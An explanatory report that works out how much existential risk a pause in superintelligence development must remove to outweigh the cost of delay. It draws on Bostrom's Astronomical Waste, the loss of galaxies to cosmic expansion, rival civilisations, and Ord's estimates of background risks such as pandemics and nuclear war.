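# How much existential risk must a pause in AI development remove to be worth the delay?

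## Bostrom's 2003 result and the break-even condition

A pause in AI development is any deliberate delay in the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Supporters argue that the extra time would let researchers and governments lower the chance that such systems kill everyone or take control for good. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book, call for a global ban with no fixed end, while others would accept a pause of some months between building such a system and releasing it. Any pause would also delay the benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases and, in the very long run, the settlement of other star systems. Judging a pause therefore requires measuring the risk it removes and the harm from delaying these benefits in the same unit.

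In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighed existential risk against delay for technological progress in general. He concluded that for a utilitarian who counts all lives equally, whenever people live them, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. The same calculation works for a two-year pause, but it gives very different answers under different assumptions.

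### Terms

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In this report, existential risk means the probability of such an event. Extinction is the plainest case. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) adds permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches mature technology; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it but irreparably wastes most of the value it could have created; and subsequent ruination, in which a good start is later permanently ruined. Bostrom intends "Earth-originating intelligent life" to include more than *Homo sapiens*, so a future could still be a success if our descendants had altered themselves so much that they were no longer our species. A wealthy civilisation of machines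 without consciousness would be a flawed realisation, since nobody would be there to enjoy the wealth.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out other definitions in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Some are based on human extinction alone, and others on loss of value, meaning either the value that actually disappears or the drop in expected value. The choice of definition affects whether a future in which AIs replace humans and then flourish counts as an existential catastrophe.

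A percentage point is an absolute change in a probability, so a fall from 10% to 9% is one point, although it removes a tenth of the risk. An expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a policy with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives. In his 2003 argument, Bostrom treats a gamble as worth exactly its expected value, however small the chance of success.

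A separate question is whose lives to count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes an impersonal perspective, which includes all the generations that might exist depending on what we do, from a person-affecting one, which considers the interests of existing people. On the impersonal view, a possible future life counts as much as a present one, while on the person-affecting view the only people who count are those who exist or will exist whatever we do. Hardly any particular future person will exist whatever we do, because a policy with large effects changes who has children with whom and when, and so which people are born.

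The length of a pause here means the number of years by which it delays superintelligence, which may differ from the number of years for which work stops. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a halt, as Bostrom warns they might, developers could advance very fast once it ends, and a two-year halt might delay superintelligence by only one year. He says a pause could come about if the leading developer gives up some of its lead, a government imposes a moratorium, or states agree on a prohibition. He expects the side effects of these routes to differ a good deal, but the break-even calculation uses only the delay and the change in risk.

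### The argument of *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom starts from the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people living good lives, so each year that nobody uses it, the lives it could have supported are lost. To estimate this loss, he takes the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, and rounds its number of stars to 10¹³.

His more cautious estimate counts only biological humans. If about 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at a time. If each life lasts about a century, or roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, each second of delay means losing more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives.

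The larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A planet-sized computer powered by a star might perform 10⁴² operations per second, and Bostrom puts the processing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second or less. One star could then run 10²⁵ minds and the supercluster 10³⁸, which comes to about 10²⁹ lives for each second of delay. He sets aside the astronomer Milan Ćirković's still larger estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives per century because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the lost entropy, and no known technology comes close to that. Bostrom's argument requires only that the numbers be enormous, whatever their exact values, and that the lives would be worth living, which is a fairly weak assumption.

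Judging by these numbers, it seems a utilitarian should advance technology as fast as possible. Bringing settlement forward by a single second would add over ten trillion lives even on the cautious count, and hardly any charity could do as much good.

Bostrom rejects this conclusion because the total value of the future is also enormous compared with what each second of delay loses. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people could realistically cause or prevent last years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses all or nearly all of it. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, and that utilitarians should replace the maxim of maximising expected utility with "Minimize existential risk!". The stakes are very large even if humanity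 stays on Earth. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom assumes that a billion people could live here for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. Reducing the risk by one millionth of a percentage point is then worth 100 million lives in expectation.

Strictly, "astronomical waste" refers to the cost of settling the universe late. The entry *Astronomical waste*, in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, observes that many writers now use the phrase for the cost of never settling it at all. Bostrom's conclusion rests on this second cost.

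The conclusion also depends on two conditions that Bostrom states. Value must add up across lives, so that one person's welfare does not count for less because many other happy people exist, and it must not count for less merely because it comes later. A person need not be a utilitarian to accept both, since someone who cares about flourishing, friendship or noble character can do the same calculation. Bostrom thinks the conditions can be relaxed a little, as long as some significant component of value keeps adding up. For instance, part of what matters could be diversity, and ever larger populations may add less and less of it.

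He says the same of time discounting, but here his result holds only if the discount rate is very low. If people discount the future at a constant 1% a year, postponing all of it by one year reduces its value by about 1%, so a one-percentage-point cut in risk justifies a delay of roughly one year instead of 10 million years. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, defend this general kind of discounting on moral grounds, including equality and the special duties people owe to those close to them. Both work at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, so some people who think such risks are important also object to the no-discounting condition.

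The argument also assumes the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, it matters that people now alive grow old and die during a delay, and Bostrom accepted in 2003 that someone who holds this view has to weigh speed against safety.

### Where the 10 million years come from

Bostrom does not derive his figure beyond a remark about the lifespan of galaxies, but a simple division reproduces it. Suppose the settled future lasts a billion years and produces value at an even rate. Ten million years are 1% of a billion, so a delay of that length loses 1% of the value. Lowering the probability of losing everything by one percentage point adds the same amount in expectation.

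The break-even delay does not depend on how many lives each century of settlement holds. On the computational estimate, a century holds 10³⁸ lives and a billion years hold 10⁴⁵. One per cent of that total is 10⁴³ lives, which is also the loss from a delay of 10 million years. With biological humans, both figures shrink by the same factor. The astronomical quantities that make the case for speed look so strong therefore don't affect the trade between speed and safety, but the length of the future does. If it lasted five billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth 50 million years of delay.

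The exchange rate is the number of percentage points of existential risk that each year of delay must remove to break even. Here it is one ten-millionth of a point per year, so a ten-year pause has to remove a millionth of a point. Nobody can estimate existential risk anywhere near that precisely. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom called totals of 10 to 20 per cent for this century fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and added that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. On these assumptions, even a tiny reduction in total risk would justify a pause. If a pause raised the risk, say by leaving humanity exposed for longer to engineered pandemics that a superintelligence could have stopped, the same arithmetic would count against it just as heavily.

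### The break-even condition

Delay may cost far more than a billionth of the future per year, and the risk from superintelligence may be large. Both possibilities call for a more general formula. Let the value of a future that starts without delay and goes well be 1. Let *p* be the transition risk, the one-off probability that the arrival of superintelligence ends in existential catastrophe, and assume for now that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. Without a pause, the expected value is

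1 − *p*.

A pause changes this in two ways. It lowers the risk by Δ*p*, so that the probability of a good outcome rises to 1 − *p* + Δ*p*. It also costs a fraction *L* of the value at stake, the delay cost, so that a good outcome is now worth only 1 − *L*. The expected value with a pause is

(1 − *p* + Δ*p*) · (1 − *L*).

The pause pays if the second expression exceeds the first. Dividing both sides by 1 − *L* and subtracting 1 − *p* gives the condition

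Δ*p* > (1 − *p*) · *L* / (1 − *L*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the total reduction in risk at which the pause breaks even.

If the transition risk is 10% and a pause loses 1% of the value at stake, the expected value is 0.90 without the pause and 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 with a pause that does nothing for safety. To break even, the pause must raise the probability of a good outcome to 0.90 / 0.99, or about 90.91%. The risk must therefore fall from 10% to about 9.09%, a reduction of 0.91 percentage points. For a ten-year pause, that is about 0.09 points per year.

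Thresholds for other values follow in the same way, in percentage points:

| Transition risk (*p*) | Delay costs 0.1% | Delay costs 1% | Delay costs 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10 | 0.99 | 10.9 (impossible) |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.91 | 10.0 (the whole risk) |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.51 | 5.6 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.1 |

The break-even threshold falls as the risk rises, because delay only postpones benefits in futures that go well, and those futures become less likely. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 90% chance of ending in disaster therefore needs about a ninth of the risk reduction that someone at 10% needs to justify the same pause, even if they agree on how much a pause would achieve.

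One entry in the table is impossible because a pause cannot remove more risk than there is. Setting Δ*p* equal to *p* in the condition reduces it to *p* > *L*, so a pause can be worthwhile only if the transition risk is larger than the fraction of value lost to the delay. A person who puts the risk at 2% should reject any pause that loses 2% or more of the value, even one that made superintelligence perfectly safe.

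Solving for *L* instead gives the largest loss from delay that a given risk reduction justifies, Δ*p* / (1 − *p* + Δ*p*). For a billion-year future, cutting the risk from 1% to zero justifies a delay of exactly 10 million years. Cutting it from 10% to 9% justifies about 11 million, and from 50% to 49% almost 20 million, which is why Bostrom could write "over" 10 million years.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) derives a similar condition by treating the launch date as a continuous choice. It contrasts transition risk, a term from the philosopher Toby Ord, with state risk, the danger that accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. The model's only drawback to waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe strikes first, so waiting raises the odds of survival as long as the probability of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the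 yearly rate of those catastrophes. The condition above takes the same form when divided by 1 − *p*, because it then compares the proportional gain in the chance of success, Δ*p* / (1 − *p*), with the loss from delay. *L* can stand for lost resources, exposure to other dangers or the deaths of people now alive, depending on which losses a person attributes to delay.

### Two simplifications

The calculation assumes that a one-year pause delays the settlement of space by one year, but the delay could be shorter. Other industries would keep developing during a pause, so a superintelligence that arrived later might start with better factories and rockets. Bostrom also suggests in the 2013 paper that a mature civilisation might do best to save most of its energy until the universe is older and colder, when some computations could run more efficiently. A civilisation that planned to wait anyway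 would lose little by starting late, apart from the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach in the meantime. However, Bostrom lists among the dangers of a pause that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, which would itself be an existential catastrophe because it would cause permanent stagnation. Δ*p* should therefore be the risk the pause removes minus the probability of a permanent ban.

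Matthew Barnett, who has argued against pausing AI, disputes the other assumption, that catastrophe leaves no value. Unlike an asteroid that sterilised the Earth, AIs that killed or displaced humanity might go on to build a large civilisation, and a utilitarian who gives no special weight to the human species has to count their welfare. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* and the discussion beneath it, he adds that few humans are utilitarians anyway, that consciousness is probably not rare, and that AIs trained on human data will probably share our broad moral concepts. Let *k* be the fraction of full value that survives a catastrophe. The expected value without a pause becomes 1 − *p*(1 − *k*), and for *k* below 1 the condition becomes Δ*p* > (1/(1 − *k*) − *p*) · *L* / (1 − *L*). In the example with a 10% risk and a 1% loss from delay, the threshold rises from 0.91 points to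 1.92 if half the value survives. If nine tenths survive, it reaches 10 points, the whole of the risk, and if AIs would do as well as humans, no reduction is enough. One critic who replied to Barnett's post thought that another agent's idea of a good experience could easily yield 100 times less value from the same computing power. That would make *k* about 0.01 and the threshold 0.92, almost the same as the original. An AI civilisation with more suffering than happiness would make *k* negative and the threshold lower still. Nobody has evidence that pins *k* down, and Barnett himself grants that it could be well below or well above 1. Those who define existential catastrophe by the value lost can reach the same result by including in *p* only the takeovers that destroy value, as long as they don't also apply *k*.

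## What a year of delay costs in lost galaxies

Bostrom's figure of 10 million years comes from treating each year of delay as the loss of one year of a fully grown civilisation's output. Delay makes all of history happen later, including the early growth. If the end date stays the same, the civilisation loses its last year, when it is at full size and has long since settled every star it was going to settle.

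This way of measuring the loss from delay only works if the future ends on a fixed date. A civilisation that never left Earth might face such a date. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) uses an estimate of about 1.1 billion years before Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life. A year of delay would then lose 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the future, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point would offset 11 million years of delay, close to Bostrom's figure.

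A civilisation that spreads through space is more likely to run out of resources than time. If it starts a year late, it finishes a year later and loses only the matter and energy that move out of reach or burn away in the meantime. Most will still be there. The fraction lost is therefore the same whether the civilisation lasts a billion years or a trillion, whereas under the first method the length of the future settled the answer. The rest of the calculation is estimating this loss, and its largest known source is the expansion of the universe.

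### Why galaxies go out of reach

The space between distant galaxies is expanding, and the farther apart two galaxies are, the faster they separate. Gravity resists this on smaller scales, so the Local Group, the cluster of 55 galaxies that includes the Milky Way, will stay together while everything beyond it drifts away. According to the standard model of cosmology, dark energy is speeding up the expansion, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the distances between groups like this one will eventually double every 12 billion years.

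To work out how far a traveller can get, cosmologists use comoving distance, which leaves out the expansion. A galaxy's comoving distance is its distance today, and it stays almost constant however much space stretches. Let *a*(*t*) be the factor by which distances have grown by time *t*, with *a* = 1 now. Light always covers one light year of space per year, but by the time *a* has reached 10, that light year is only a tenth of a light year on today's map. The total distance that light leaving now can ever cover, measured on that map, is

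*R* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), from today to the infinite future.

Because *a* eventually grows exponentially, later years add less and less, and the sum stays finite. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years. A signal sent today will never reach a galaxy that is now farther away than that. The sphere inside this limit is the reachable universe, which Ord calls the affectable universe. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, uses slightly different measurements of the expansion and gets 16.6 billion.

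The limit lies beyond the distance at which galaxies start to recede faster than light, about 14.4 billion light years. Light can catch some galaxies that are now past that distance, because space also expands behind a signal and carries it forward. Ord explains that people often confuse the two distances.

### The yearly loss

A signal that leaves a year late misses the first year of the journey. Since *a* is 1 today, that year's leg is one light year long, and the reachable radius therefore shrinks by one light year per year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so a small proportional change in the radius changes the volume by three times as much:

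3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year.

Counting galaxies gives the same result. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, which puts about 17 billion galaxies inside the sphere. He calculates 17.5 billion and rounds it to 20 billion because the density is uncertain. The outermost shell, one light year thick, holds about three galaxies, and three out of 17 billion is again 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion per year, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, is the same number rounded. His estimated losses grow almost in proportion to the length of the delay: 0.02% of the galaxies for a million years, 2% for 100 million and about 20% for a billion.

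Losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second, but Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because, like Bostrom, he considers the loss tiny relative to what remains. The break-even condition depends only on this relative loss. As long as galaxies are spread evenly, their density cancels out, so astronomers' disagreement about the number of small, faint galaxies doesn't affect the result.

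If the transition risk is small, a pause must remove 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ percentage points of existential risk for each year it lasts. A ten-year pause loses about two billionths of the future, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by about two ten-millionths of a percentage point. That is a one in 550 million chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would make up for about 55 million years of delay, over five times Bostrom's figure. The required reduction is smaller when the transition risk is higher. At a risk of 50%, it is 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ points per year, and cutting the risk to 49% would make up for a delay of about 108 million years.

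A loss this small can also be made up without reducing existential risk. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilisation achieves in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. It would also be worthwhile if it made ships faster by one part in 16.5 billion, because the volume within reach grows with the cube of their speed.

All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density. Ord considers the alternatives using *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets *w* at −1, and observations put it within about 10% of that. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite, so the results are roughly similar. If *w* were above −1/3, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and delay would no longer put galaxies out of reach.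 If *w* were below −1, expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms by a particular date, so the future would have a fixed end and the first way of measuring the loss from delay would apply again.

### Slower ships

Ships would travel slower than light. At a constant fraction *v* of light speed, they can reach only *v* × 16.5 billion light years, and the volume within reach is proportional to *v*³. At 10% of light speed, a civilisation can reach a thousandth as many galaxies as it could at light speed. But a year's delay also shrinks the radius by *v* light years instead of one, so *v* cancels out and the fraction of reachable galaxies lost stays at 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ord finds much the same proportional losses for every speed between 2% and 100% of light speed.

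Below about 2% of light speed, ships would stay within some 300 million light years, where galaxies are clumped together and the even-density assumption breaks down. Below about 0.2%, they might not escape the Milky Way's gravity at all, and cosmic expansion would not reduce what they could reach. Someone who thinks ships will quite likely be this slow should still use roughly the same exchange rate. Even a one-in-ten chance that ships can cross between galaxies accounts for nearly all the expected value, because they could then reach billions of galaxies instead of one.

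Expansion gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes, so Ord assumes that travellers stop along the way and accelerate again. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) instead models probes that fly straight to their targets without refuelling. It calculates that they could travel 4.0 billion light years if launched at 50% of light speed, 7.6 billion at 80%, and 13.3 billion at 99%. The first figure is about half the distance a ship holding its speed would cover. For probes launched at half the speed of light, the same kind of equations give a fractional loss of about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ from a one-year delay, only slightly smaller than before. The loss is smaller because a probe that leaves later starts at full speed, while one that left earlier has already begun to slow down.

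Armstrong and Sandberg also examined whether anyone could launch so many probes. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart and use the material to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The swarm begins with one square kilometre of panels, and each batch of collectors powers the making of the next. This takes 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers then fire probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from raw materials on arrival. The version that needs the most energy sends two fusion-braked probes to each of 762 million galaxies at 80% of light speed. It uses about six hours of the Sun's output, allowing for inefficiency.

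The plan depends on self-copying machines that nobody has built, and Armstrong and Sandberg concede that their estimate for braking with nuclear fission may be its least conservative part. But even large errors in these assumptions would barely change the estimated loss from delay. If the machines weighed 500 tonnes each instead of 30 grams, the same launch would take 11,400 years, and waiting that long would lose about two millionths of the reachable universe. The plan matters more for estimating how long a pause would delay the first launches. If they could follow within decades of superintelligence, a one-year pause would probably delay them by close to a year, because there would be no long series of later tasks in which to make up the lost time.

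Some people may value distant settlements only if those settlements can send messages home. Olson calculates that a colony can do this only within *v*/(1 + *v*) times the full radius, which at close to light speed is half the radius and an eighth of the volume. This smaller region is a fixed proportion of the reachable universe, so it shrinks by the same fraction each year, and the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay stays the same.

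### Stars that are already burning

Stars are burning fuel that a later civilisation could have used. Hanson and colleagues put the Sun's lifetime at about 10 billion years, so it burns roughly 10⁻¹⁰ of its fuel each year. The Milky Way burns about the same fraction. Ord puts its light output at 4 × 10³⁷ watts, and Armstrong and Sandberg count about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars. If these average half the Sun's mass, each year they give off about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ of all the light they will ever emit.

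Adding the Sun's rate to the loss from expansion gives 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year. This raises the exchange rate to 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ points per year, so one point offsets 36 million years of delay instead of 55 million. The Sun's rate may not apply to remote galaxies. Even at light speed, reaching the nearer half of the reachable galaxies takes up to 30 billion years, and by then Sun-like stars will have burned out, leaving small ones that use their fuel far more slowly. But space stretches during the journey, so a ship that leaves one year late arrives about five years late at a galaxy in the middle of the range. The slower burning reduces the loss and the later arrival increases it, probably leaving it at or below the Sun's rate.

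The energy lost as starlight would matter much less to a civilisation with better ways of getting energy. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that a star gives off only about 7 × 10⁻⁴ of its mass as energy over its lifetime. According to Ord, matter that spirals into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as light, some 80 times as much. If a civilisation could do that with the remains of stars, a year of burning would use up only about 10⁻¹² of the available energy, which is under 1% of the loss from expansion. Most ordinary matter is in thin gas between galaxies, and if the civilisation could use that gas too, the share lost to starlight would be smaller still.

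### Saving energy for a colder universe

Bostrom's suggestion that a mature civilisation might save its energy for a colder universe rests on the fact that computation can take less energy in colder surroundings. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, which is proportional to the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the computer's heat. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, and it cools as the universe expands. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that it will stop cooling in 1.4 trillion years, at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. The same energy would then allow up to 10³⁰ times as much computation as it does today. The researchers suggest that advanced civilisations may therefore gather resources, go dormant and wait, and that this is why we don't see any.

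If they are right, the first way of measuring the loss from delay fails for any civilisation that values computation, including one made up of simulated minds. Such a civilisation still loses galaxies by starting late, but the factor of 10³⁰ multiplies the value of every galaxy equally, so the yearly loss remains 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the total.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the physics of that hypothesis. They argue that erasing information uses up negentropy, a measure of how far a system is from equilibrium, and that one bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of information at any temperature. The universe today is full of matter that is out of equilibrium, and a computer can transfer its waste entropy to that matter instead of to the background radiation. Waiting for the universe to cool therefore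 gains a civilisation nothing until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up that matter's negentropy.

This reply removes the reward for waiting, but it doesn't justify returning to the first method. Negentropy is also a stock, so a bit that nobody uses this year can still erase a bit next year, unless natural processes have wasted it. Bennett and colleagues see a reason to take control of matter early, since matter left alone moves towards equilibrium, but they don't estimate the yearly waste. Starlight is one part of it, and Sandberg and colleagues list others, including gas blown out of galaxies by galactic winds and massive stars that collapse into black holes. They consider the losses to winds uncertain, so the figure for waste is less secure than the figure for expansion.

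### Rival civilisations

Ord's calculation assumes that the reachable universe is otherwise empty, but Hanson and colleagues argue that it probably isn't. They assume that advanced life requires several very unlikely steps, in which case the chance that it has appeared by a given date rises steeply with time. Most civilisations should then arise far later than ours, on planets around small stars that burn for trillions of years, so it is odd that we are here so early. They propose that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising inside their territory, so that civilisations can only arise early. We don't see the others because they expand at a large fraction of light speed, so their light arrives only shortly before they do.

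They estimate from this model that such civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies.

Under these conditions a late start costs territory. Suppose that a rival is already expanding at speed *v*, that our descendants expand at the same speed, and that the two meet *T* years after our descendants set out. The border then lies at a distance of *vT*. If our descendants leave one year later, the rival advances by *v* light years in the meantime. The two sides split the remaining gap, so the border ends up *v*/2 closer to us. If the same happens in every direction, the fraction of territory lost is

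3 × (*v*/2) / (*vT*) = 3 / (2*T*).

Speed cancels out again. The yearly loss is 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ if the meeting comes after 2 billion years and 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ if it comes after 200 million, or about four and 40 times the loss from expansion. Some borders would lie farther out than the nearest one, so the true losses are probably somewhat lower.

| What delay loses | Fraction lost per year | Points of risk per year to break even | Delay that one point repays |
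|---|---|---|---|
| A year of output in a billion-year future | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years |
| Galaxies lost to expansion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 55 million years |
| Expansion plus starlight at the Sun's rate | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 36 million years |
| Territory, with rivals met after 2 billion years | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 13 million years |
| Territory, with rivals met after 200 million years | 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 million years |

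These figures assume a small transition risk.

The quality of rival civilisations makes little difference to the exchange rate between delay and extinction risk. If rivals would live well in the galaxies they settle, each galaxy we lose to them matters less. But the same rivals would take over our whole territory if humanity died out, so their quality reduces the loss from extinction and the loss from delay in the same proportion. The exchange rate is undefined only if rivals would do exactly as well as our descendants, because then neither delay nor extinction would reduce the value of those galaxies.

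The evidence for rivals is thin, consisting of the date we appeared, the absence of visible aliens, and a model of how life evolves. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that we would look less early if small stars rarely had habitable planets, perhaps because of flares or because one side of the planet always faces the star. They reply that this objection requires ruling out nearly all small stars, even though life might evolve there in ways it didn't on Earth, for instance on ocean-covered planets.

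Someone unsure whether rivals exist should use a yearly loss close to the one for an empty universe. Our descendants can reach about 20 billion galaxies without rivals but get at most 30 million with them, so the empty universe accounts for most of the expected value even if it is unlikely. Someone 99% sure of meeting rivals after 2 billion years should use a yearly loss of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is still closer to the empty-universe figure than to the 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ that would apply if rivals were certain.

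Even if someone is certain that rivals are 200 million years away, a ten-year pause needs to remove only 7.5 millionths of a percentage point of existential risk to make up for the lost galaxies. Other events during the pause matter far more. A background risk of just one in a million per year would cause over 5,000 times the expected loss from cosmic expansion.

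## Other existential risks during and after a pause

Background risk is the yearly probability of existential catastrophe from causes other than superintelligence, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If a safe superintelligence would end these dangers, each year of delay exposes humanity to them for another year. A year's delay puts only a few galaxies beyond humanity's reach, while a catastrophe during the pause would put all of them beyond reach.

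Let *h* be the background risk. If it stays constant, humanity survives a pause of *T* years with probability e^(−*hT*), so the delay cost is *L* = 1 − e^(−*hT*). Putting this into the break-even condition gives

Δ*p* > (1 − *p*) · (e^(*hT*) − 1).

For pauses of up to a few decades, the last factor is very nearly *hT*. When the transition risk is small, a pause must therefore remove about *h* of existential risk for each year it lasts.

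### The size of the background risk

Ord gave the fullest set of estimates in *The Precipice*, where he put a number on the chance that each danger causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, a forum post from the year the book came out, goes through them. Without AI, they are:

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years | In percentage points |
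|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.33 |
| Unforeseen man-made risks | 1 in 30 | 3.33 |
| Other man-made risks | 1 in 50 | 2.00 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.10 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| All natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Sum | about 1 in 11 | 8.99 |

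Ord assigned another one in ten to AI whose goals conflict with ours, but that is part of the transition risk. A 9% risk per century, spread evenly, is 0.094% per year. Each year of delay then adds about 0.09 percentage points of existential risk, an expected loss about five million times that from a year of cosmic expansion.

*The Precipice Revisited* (Ord 2024) later reviewed four of the main dangers but gave no new numbers, because Ord had rounded the old ones to roughly the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. He thinks climate risk has fallen, since emissions are well below the worst pathway that scientists had modelled and the climate looks less likely to respond very strongly to them. He thinks nuclear risk has risen because of the war in Ukraine, a likely arms race and a collapse in funding for work on arms control. He sees some changes that raise pandemic risk and others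 that lower it. The climate and nuclear revisions barely affect the sum, which would rise from 9.0% to 9.1% if nuclear risk tripled and climate risk vanished.

Engineered pandemics and the two catch-all categories make up over 96% of the sum, and their estimates have the least evidence behind them. Ord warns that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and MichaelA thinks that even this understates the uncertainty. A post in the blog series *Exaggerating the risks* argues that Ord gives too little support for his figure on engineered pandemics. It adds that many of Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists. Ranking many dangers by estimated probability also tends to put overestimated ones at the top.

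Even for war, where records exist, estimates of extinction risk depend on the method. The forum analysis *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits statistical curves to the death tolls of past conflicts. The 95th percentile of its estimates is 5.02%, which its author considers far too high. The author most trusts the fits to the deadliest years, which imply that extinction by war is astronomically unlikely in any given year.

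Natural risks remain even if one dismisses every man-made danger, so the table below ranges from natural causes alone to three times Ord's total. It assumes a small transition risk.

| Risks that superintelligence would end | Risk per century | Points per year to break even | Delay that one point repays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural causes only | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Also natural pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage | 0.32% | 0.0032 | 310 years |
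| All non-AI risks, at a third of Ord's total | 3% | 0.03 | 33 years |
| All non-AI risks, at Ord's total | 9% | 0.09 | 11 years |
| All non-AI risks, at three times Ord's total | 27% | 0.31 | 3 years |

On Ord's estimates, reducing existential risk by one percentage point makes up for 11 years of delay, compared with 55 million years if we count only the galaxies lost by waiting. If the transition risk is 10%, a ten-year pause must remove 0.85 percentage points of risk to be worth the delay.

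This changes the verdict on an example from an opponent of pausing on the Effective Altruism Forum, who would reject a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points but would seriously consider one that lowered it by 10 points. If lost galaxies were the only loss from delay, 0.001 points would be more than 10,000 times the reduction needed to justify a five-year pause. With Ord's background risk and a 10% transition risk, the threshold is 0.43 points, so 0.001 points falls short by a factor of about 400. A person can therefore agree with the opponent on both cases without giving future lives less weight than present ones.

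### Which risks a pause prolongs

A year of delay adds the full 0.09 points of existential risk only if superintelligence would end all these risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, expects a safe superintelligence to end natural dangers by inventing protective technologies, or by settling space so that civilisation would continue if Earth were destroyed. It is less clear that it would end every risk on Ord's list. His "other" man-made risks are dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. A superintelligence might be helpless against powerful aliens, and it could make a dystopia easier to run. If it ended only the risk from engineered pandemics, a year of delay would add 0.034 points.

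The risk a pause adds also depends on when other dangers arise. McAleese thinks the largest risks apart from AI come from technologies that nobody has built yet, and that these risks arrive as one-off hazards instead of building up steadily. If such a technology will appear in 2050 with a 3% chance of catastrophe, and a superintelligence already in place would prevent that catastrophe, then delaying superintelligence from 2035 to 2045 adds none of this risk, while delaying it from 2045 to 2055 adds the full 3 percentage points. A constant rate of 0.09 points a year averages over cases like these, so it could be far too high or too low for a particular pause.

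Defences that don't depend on superintelligence would also make waiting less dangerous. Ord mentions genetic sequencing that could spot an unknown pathogen in waste water, better air filtering, and a form of ultraviolet light that may kill germs without harming people. If governments installed these widely before superintelligence was due, humanity would face a smaller pandemic risk during a pause.

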